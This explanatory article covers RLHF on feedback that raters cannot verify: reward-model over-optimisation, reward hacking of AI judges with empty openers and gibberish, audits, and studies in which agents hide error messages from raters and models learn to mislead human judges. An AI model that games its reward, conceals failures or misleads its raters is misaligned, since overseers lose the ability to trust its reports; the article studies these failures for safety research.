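# Training AI on human feedback that cannot be verified: how it fails, and whether breaking tasks into parts makes oversight reliable

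## What does it mean to train on feedback that nobody can check?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an output good, such as what makes a reply helpful or a summary readable. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the approach to early work on simulated control tasks and to a 2017 study in which people chose between clips of an AI agent playing Atari games. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

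Training on human feedback works as intended only if the people giving it can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably determine whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. The code is an unverifiable output, meaning that the judge lacks the time, skill or information to establish whether it is correct. Whether an output is unverifiable depends on the judge, so a proof that baffles a schoolteacher may be routine for a number theorist. Training continues even when the judge cannot verify an output, because the judge still gives a verdict, which becomes a reward that changes the model.

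### The training pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later recipes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but did not reliably follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting model that answered requests.

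Next, the researchers sampled several outputs for each prompt, and a rater (a person who scores or compares outputs) ranked between four and nine of them. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison records which output the rater preferred, but not whether either was true.

A reward model then turns the preferences into scores. It is usually a language model itself, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Researchers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of output *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

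$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

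where *y*_w is the output the rater chose and *y*_l the one the rater passed over. If raters tend to choose fluent errors over clumsy truths, the best-fitting reward model scores fluent errors higher, and nothing in the fit looks wrong.

In the last step the researchers train the policy, which is the model whose outputs the judge scores, to earn a high reward. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

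The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs over a set of prompts *D*. This is the proxy reward, the number that training maximises, as distinct from the quality the developers want. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate the divergence, one samples many outputs from the new policy, divides each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new policy favours outputs the starting model would almost never have written. The constant β controls how heavily drift is penalised.

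This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with each output's probability reweighted by its score. If one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

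Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training that keeps raising the score after true quality has stopped improving. But the penalty doesn't measure truth. If the starting model already writes plausible falsehoods fairly often, the policy can write more of them with little increase in the penalty.

Training on human feedback works well when raters can check the answers. For example, when an answer should use only information from a supplied text, raters can compare it with that text. On tasks like this, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

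### Human judges, AI judges and automatic checks

The judge is the person or model whose verdict becomes the reward. It may be a human rater, a reward model fitted to raters' choices, or another language model standing in for the rater. In the last case, the reward is AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by the AI company Anthropic, a language model uses written principles to pick the better of two outputs. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, and an AI preference less than a cent.

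His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, while AI preference data are low in noise but high in bias. This difference matters because noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, while a bias pushes the policy the same way every time. If an AI judge overrates long answers, the policy learns to write long answers. AI feedback is cheaper, but it doesn't make an output checkable, since the AI judge may be just as unable as a human to tell whether the output is correct.

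A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as matching a known answer or passing a set of software tests. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) credit such rewards with large gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and code. They contrast these areas with "fuzzy" tasks that have no easy and objective check, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy and research on AI alignment. Even a verifiable reward reflects only what the check tests, so a model can be rewarded for a correct final answer that it reached through faulty reasoning.

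Developers often train one model on both kinds of feedback. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. Much training therefore still depends on somebody's opinion, despite the success of automatic checks.

### Why a judge cannot check

Sometimes the judge lacks the skill. A car owner hears from one garage that the gearbox needs replacing and from another that a new seal will do. She can study both quotes all afternoon and still not know. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, put people in roughly this position with exam questions, many of which called for specialist knowledge. Working without AI help, the four participants whose results they kept got 57% right. (They set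 aside a fifth, who scored 84%, because the experiment needed people who lacked the relevant knowledge.)

People may also be unable to check an answer because they lack the time to read material they could understand. In a second test, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, participants answered 49% of the questions correctly, again excluding one who did far better. Ye and Benton point out that time also limits feedback during training, because an expert who can judge each output may not be able to keep up with a policy that produces thousands of them. In their experiments, training directly on expert scores took on the order of 100,000 graded samples.

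The judge may also be unable to see the relevant facts. If a plumber reports that the pipe behind the kitchen wall is sound, a landlord who can't see the pipe can't confirm this, even with a plumber's expertise and plenty of time. Similarly, a rater can't confirm an AI agent's report that it searched a customer database and found no complaints if the rater sees only the report, not a record of the search.

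In all these cases there is a correct answer, and someone with enough time, skill or information could find it. But the remedies differ. Splitting a long output among many reviewers saves each of them time. It helps with missing skill only if the parts are easier to check than the whole, and with a hidden fact only if one of the parts reveals it.

Tasks on which experts disagree are even harder. Two experienced surgeons might examine the same patient with back pain and disagree about whether to operate. They may still disagree after pooling their notes and talking for an hour, because they weigh the chance of relief against the risk of complications differently. More skill, time or access would not settle the disagreement, and there is no trusted verdict that anyone could use to tell that training had gone wrong. Averaging the experts' judgments only shows how many held each view.

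Disagreement among experts can also produce majority preferences that no reward model can match. Suppose three experts rank treatment plans X, Y and Z, the first in the order X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three plans the same score, so it does not reflect any of the two-to-one majorities. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes such cyclic preferences as a known weakness of the formula.

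Raters sometimes disagree even about ordinary training data. Those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. The figure doesn't distinguish real differences of judgement from mistakes, and because it comes from hired contractors, it gives little idea of how much experts would disagree on a contested question.

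### How approval can favour the worse policy

Suppose raters approve or reject answers to questions that do have right answers, but which the raters cannot always check. A policy's approval rate depends on how often it is right and on how often raters approve its right and its wrong answers:

approval = (share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × approval of wrong answers)

| | Answers that are right | Raters approve right answers | Raters approve wrong answers | Overall approval |
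|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Policy B | 55% | 90% | 50% | 72% |

The sum is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 for policy A and 0.495 + 0.225 = 0.72 for policy B. Policy B is wrong more often, but raters approve its answers ten percentage points more often, so training on approval favours B. B's users fare worse even if they see only approved answers, because about 31% of B's approved answers are wrong, compared with about 13% of A's.

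This can happen even when raters are right most of the time. B would tie with A once raters approved 28% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% of A's. Testing the raters on A's answers beforehand would give little warning, because they judge 86% of those correctly. Working just as carefully, they judge only 72% of B's answers correctly, because B's errors are harder to spot. Raters' accuracy depends on the answers they judge, and training changes those answers.

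The arithmetic only requires that some wrong answers look better than others and that training makes the better-looking ones more common, so it applies even if the policy does not aim to deceive. We need experiments to find out how often this happens in real training runs.

### Gold labels and performance gap recovered

One column of the table shows how many answers are right, which a developer usually would not know. To fill in that column, researchers need gold labels, trusted verdicts on correctness that they keep out of training and use only to measure accuracy. They usually get these labels by choosing a task with known answers and hiding those answers from the judge. Burns and colleagues state that they use such labels for scientific purposes, and that none will exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

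Their measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR). In their experiments a small, weak model plays the part of the human judge and labels examples, and a larger, stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers also train a copy of the strong model on correct labels, as a ceiling. Then

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

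where each term is a score on the same test. If the weak model gets 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model trained on weak labels reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the weak labels did as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the strong model ended up no better than its supervisor. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks.

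In one setting of *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), accuracy rose from 42.4% to 54.2% when the researchers kept only training examples with correct final answers. The result is useful as a comparison, but nobody could apply this filter where the answers are unknown.

Because PGR is a ratio, small changes in performance can move it a lot when the gap is narrow, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid where the weak model beats the supposed ceiling. PGR also depends on the quality of the gold labels. Ye and Benton, who apply the same idea to fuzzy tasks, use a strong language model in place of a human expert. Training on that model's scores raised the quality of a small model's short stories by 39 points. Training against a weaker judge recovered 8% of that gain, or about three points, even though the researchers used the stronger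 model to choose the best point to stop training. Those points are one AI system's ratings of the stories, which are a less objective standard than a known answer to an exam question.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let a weaker judge correctly supervise a more capable system. Bowman and colleagues add that the supervision should stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. To test for this, they propose "sandwiching" experiments, in which a model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. One large family of these methods uses decomposition, which means splitting a task or an argument into parts, judging the parts separately and combining the verdicts. A reviewer who cannot check a million lines of code might be able to check a twenty-line function, but a program can fail even when every function in it looks fine.

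The remaining questions are what goes wrong when a policy trains on judgments that the judge cannot verify, and whether judging the parts of a task instead of the whole fixes the problem.

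## Why does training against a flawed judge make outputs worse?

A flawed judge can still improve a model if better outputs usually get higher scores, because picking high-scoring outputs then beats picking at random. But an output can rank first because it is good, because the judge overrated it, or both. If a company interviews five people for a job and hires the top scorer, it will probably get a good worker who also had a good day. If it interviews five thousand, the top scorer probably had an exceptionally good day, so the interview overstates their ability by more.

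To put numbers on this, suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error. Let quality and error vary independently across the starting model's outputs, each following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then scores about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6, again split evenly. Selecting harder added about a point of quality, but it also nearly doubled the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for such cases:

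$$\text{expected quality at score } s \;=\; s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Under this rule, quality rises whenever the score does. Independent error makes the score overstate quality, but it doesn't make outputs worse. Quality falls only if the judge becomes less reliable on the outputs that selection favours.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy learns to write answers far longer than any in those comparisons. At that length, extra words don't improve the answer but still raise its score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

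### Measuring the rise and fall

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of outputs. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found human labels too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Because they defined the gold model's score as true quality, they could measure quality at any point.

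The experiments used two methods to optimise for the proxy score. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise that score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers described the gold score with two formulas. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as the measure of how far optimisation has gone:

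$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constant *a* sets how much quality improves per unit of distance at first, and *b* sets how quickly that rate falls as distance grows. Researchers fit both constants separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues think *b* mostly reflects the reward model scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on.

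For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples, as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gold score behaves like this:

| Samples drawn (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
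| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2, or about 148 samples, and most of it comes from the first 16. It falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b* = 4, or 24 million samples, which is more than anyone would draw for a single answer.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* can, because each update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-*n* it grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Reinforcement learning also has to move the policy further to improve or worsen its outputs by the same amount, so the same KL divergence has different effects under the two methods. Under the second formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

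Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxy models had a smaller *b* and that training on more comparisons helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. They tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively, so the curves may not hold for more capable ones.

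The problem persists without a separate reward model. "Direct alignment" methods train the policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. The proxy for true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's output to a human-written one. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

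Real human judgements follow the same pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised policies against it. Moderate optimisation produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimisation produced summaries that they liked less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues probably understates the difficulty for outputs that cannot be verified. Their gold model was correct by definition, so the experiment measures only a reward model's errors in predicting its labeller and, as they acknowledge, leaves out the labeller's own mistakes. When raters cannot check an answer, their mistakes add to the reward model's errors. A larger reward model doesn't fix the raters' mistakes and may copy them more accurately.

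### Why penalties and early stopping help only in part

If quality rises and then falls, the natural remedy is to stop training near the peak. The KL penalty is meant to have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle after moving less far, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

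Stopping early also requires knowing when output quality peaks. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how a training run typically looks healthy because the training reward is still climbing, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. A developer with good evaluations can go back to the best version. But if nobody can check the outputs, the developer has no such evaluations and sees only the training reward, which keeps rising.

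The fitted curves don't solve this problem, because finding *a* and *b* requires gold scores. A developer could fit them on a similar task with known answers and assume that the same values apply. But the judge probably makes more mistakes on the task without known answers, so the peak may come sooner there.

Collecting fresh labels during training could delay the peak in the gold score. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model in *k* rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance, would add *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which they did not test, and that the new labels are right. Raters who mistake a fluent error for a good answer in the first round are likely to do so again in the second.

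A penalty for moving away from the starting model can fail even when the policy has hardly moved. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for judges whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. With such a judge, outputs with absurdly high scores are rare, but still common enough for the policy to exploit despite the penalty.

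Suppose the starting model produces an output scoring above *t* with probability 1/*t*², for large *t*. It then writes an output worth a million points or more once in a trillion attempts. Now change the policy so that it writes one once in 100,000 attempts. The average reward rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.00016, because it weights the large change in that output's probability by how seldom the new policy writes it:

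$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.00016$$

The quality of the other 99,999 outputs is unchanged, so the average user gains nothing. A still more extreme output would give the same 10 points with an even smaller KL penalty, and no penalty of ordinary strength would prevent it.

This trick stops working when errors are light-tailed, as on a bell curve. Extreme scores are so improbable under the starting model that producing them even occasionally requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. But they add that the error doesn't seem to be independent in practice. For example, a judge that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

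The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies with high rewards and tiny KL divergences exist, but not that current training finds them. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring text, and their best find was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. Capping the reward rules out this failure because it depends on extremely high scores. A judge that can only accept or reject caps the reward in this way, but it can still accept wrong answers.

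### Collapse that any reader can see

Over-optimisation sometimes ends in degenerate outputs, which are empty, repetitive, formulaic or nonsensical but still earn a high reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an example by accident, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy on reasoning problems with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and rewarded responses it classified as correct. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently accepted.

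The researchers then gave various judges ten empty responses of this kind, including single punctuation marks. On questions from a mix of subjects, the Qwen judge accepted them 51% of the time on average and LLaMA3-70B 66%, even though both judges had the reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 10% overall, but 29% when the response was "Thought process:". OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, although both did worse with some responses on another set of questions.

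Zhao and colleagues mostly fixed the problem by retraining. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges almost never accepted the empty responses, which were not in that data. However, the larger judge still accepted a lone comma on about 5% of questions in one test. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably stop them from accepting empty responses.

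This repair was easy because people don't need expertise to see that the response "Solution" doesn't answer the problem. The researchers could produce 20,000 correct labels without checking any mathematics, which would not have been possible for 20,000 subtly flawed proofs.

Reward models can also overrate outright nonsense. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a model to find gibberish that would score highly, using only the scores as feedback. One of the reward models they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. This reward model gave the most successful gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. All 800 samples beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, and none beat the GPT-5 answer. The reward model therefore overrates particular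 kinds of nonsense, which optimisation can find, rather than nonsense in general.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched outside natural language and used no KL penalty. Ordinary training would be unlikely to reach such text, because a normal starting model would almost never write it. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues saw, but it shows that a reward model can do very well on a benchmark of ordinary answers and still fail badly when a policy optimises against it.

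### Decline that looks like improvement

A KL penalty is good at preventing gibberish because it keeps the policy close to a model that writes fluently, but fluent text can still be bad. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured what people had rated lowest. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing coherently as it learned to produce what raters disliked. Although the cause was a bug and not a flawed judge, the case shows that developers can learn little from readable text about what training has rewarded.

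Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reward hacking rarely looks like total collapse. More often, the model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers want. They suggest this happens because a judge reduces many qualities to a single score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training can drift towards it. This hypothesis ties together many findings, but the survey does not test it experimentally.

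Outputs get worse in different ways depending on the judge. The RLHF Book mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Models have also learned to persuade raters that wrong answers are right, to imitate the judge's verdict, and to satisfy a checklist without doing the task properly.

The two kinds of failure need different checks. When a policy collapses into openers, anyone who reads a few outputs will notice, and the sudden drop in length is visible in the training logs. If the policy has learned to write more convincing errors, reading a few outputs may falsely reassure the reader. Asking the original raters to check again doesn't help, because training has made them more likely to approve the outputs.

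### What audits can correct

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a developer could learn from the training process alone. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They consider a judge that either accepts or rejects each response and doesn't change during training. For simplicity they assume that it accepts every correct response, so that its only mistakes are accepted errors. The average reward is then

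$$p = p_G + p_H$$

where *p*_G is the probability that the policy gives a correct response and *p*_H the probability that it gives an accepted error. Swapping correct responses for accepted errors leaves the reward unchanged, so nothing in the objective resists it.

In the simplest case, a prompt has three possible responses: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Each training update boosts the accepted responses in proportion to how often the policy already gives them, so the more common of the two becomes even more common relative to the other. The logarithm of *p*_H/*p*_G changes at the rate (1 − *p*)(*p*_H − *p*_G), where *p*_H is the probability of the accepted error, *p*_G is the probability of the correct response and *p* is their sum. In larger models, changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors more likely still. For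 example, if correct responses are more carefully formatted than rejected ones, and accepted errors are more carefully formatted still, then learning to format carefully favours the errors.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start of training therefore matters a great deal. In one set of simulations, the reward rose in every case, but correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

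Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot, on its own, show whether this is happening. Two training runs could make the same random choices and get the same verdicts from the judge, even if every accepted response is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The policy would then get the same updates and write the same responses in both, so the logs would be identical. An alarm that relies only on the logs would go off in both runs or in neither. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct responses.

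The proof rules out a guarantee that works for every task, but outside knowledge can still help. Someone who knows that "Solution" cannot be an answer to a maths problem can tell the two runs apart immediately, which is why collapse is easier to catch than a convincing mistake.

A KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves from the starting model, but not in which direction. By the same analysis, the probability of accepted errors can differ from the starting model's by at most √(KL/2). With a KL divergence of 0.02, that is ten percentage points. At 2 or more, the bound no longer limits the change, and choosing the best of 148 samples already gives a KL divergence of 4.

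Some independent information about which accepted responses are correct would help. Moya and colleagues call this an audit and use it to adjust each training update. The adjustment makes the errors found by audits less likely, but leaves out any part of that change that would alter how fast acceptance is rising, so that the probability taken from errors goes to correct responses.

One experiment trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited.

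Auditing a quarter of the responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, which is encouraging, but the task was unusually favourable. The audits were always right. The hint also encouraged one particular kind of error, so the errors the audits caught probably resembled those they missed. The formal guarantee assumes that audits cover every error the policy makes, but partial audits can work when reducing the audited errors also reduces the others. Choosing responses to audit at random gives the right correction on average if every accepted response has some chance of being chosen, but with few audits the correction may be too noisy to rely on.

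Audits are most promising when experts can check any given output but lack the time to check them all. They can audit a random sample, and training can extend the benefit to the outputs they don't check. If nobody has the skill or information to check an output, an audit only adds another unreliable verdict. If reviewers audit only the outputs they find easy to check, the guarantee does not cover errors in the harder ones, which have no chance of being audited.

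## Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Training can reward a policy for making its errors harder to spot, as the approval rates of policies A and B illustrated. Mathematics can establish this incentive, but only experiments can show whether real models respond to it. A model might learn to give better answers instead, or it might never produce a convincing error for the judge to reward. If a model does learn to mislead its raters, it is even harder to establish whether it does so on purpose.

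### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who cannot see everything an AI agent did. In its main example, an agent sets up software on a computer, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation does not appear in the log.

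An agent that installs the driver and stops there earns 1 point. If it then tries to install CUDA, its total is 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. If it hides a failure, it loses another point, for a total of −5. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it and logging any error has the highest average score, at 3.5, compared with 3 for trying it and hiding any error and 1 for stopping after the driver.

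The rater, however, cannot distinguish a hidden failure from a decision to stop after the driver, because both leave a log that mentions only the driver. If the rater considers these explanations equally likely, such a log looks worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2. That is better than the −4 for a failure the agent reports openly, so hiding errors looks best:

| What the agent does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
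|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

With enough comparisons, a reward model learns the values in the right-hand column, and training against it favours hiding errors. This happens whenever the rater, on seeing such a log, gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. With *r* = 1, the threshold is 83%, so even a rater who thinks that four in five of these logs conceal a failure rewards concealment. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched to honest logging exactly at the predicted threshold.

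They call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and the rater overestimates its results by more on average. In this example, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 points averaged over all attempts, but doesn't overestimate the honest policy at all.

More suspicious raters can cause a different failure, overjustification, in which the agent does something less valuable so that the rater underestimates its work less. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the driver hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would score that at −4.4. Trying the CUDA installation and logging the result is worth −2.5, and the rater would score it at −2.5 too, so training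 favours an attempt that will probably fail.

Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both failures with his childhood chores in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room while his parents are trying to watch television, just so they see him cleaning.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof rests on an identity:

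$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}$$

The policy that training favours looks better than the best policy but is worth less, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That larger gap must come from more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the same events always produce the same log, and that the rater doesn't know which policy produced a log. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew the policy would allow correctly for hidden errors, and the incentive would disappear. The theorem describes the policy that would score highest, which a real training run may never reach.

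Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model for what the rater believed about unseen events. This produced the best policy in three of four toy cases, though partly by luck in one. It didn't work when the agent hid errors from a moderately suspicious rater. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices cannot show how much they would value each possibility separately. The correction also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, and nobody knows these for real raters.

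### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes models better at fooling people. They chose tasks with gold labels and asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Both policies were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

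The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. They trained a task-specific one using people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one using preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

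For the main results, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which version of the model they were judging.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
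|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the rise in approval did not reflect better work. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, false approvals rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. After task-specific training, the raters were wrong more than half the time.

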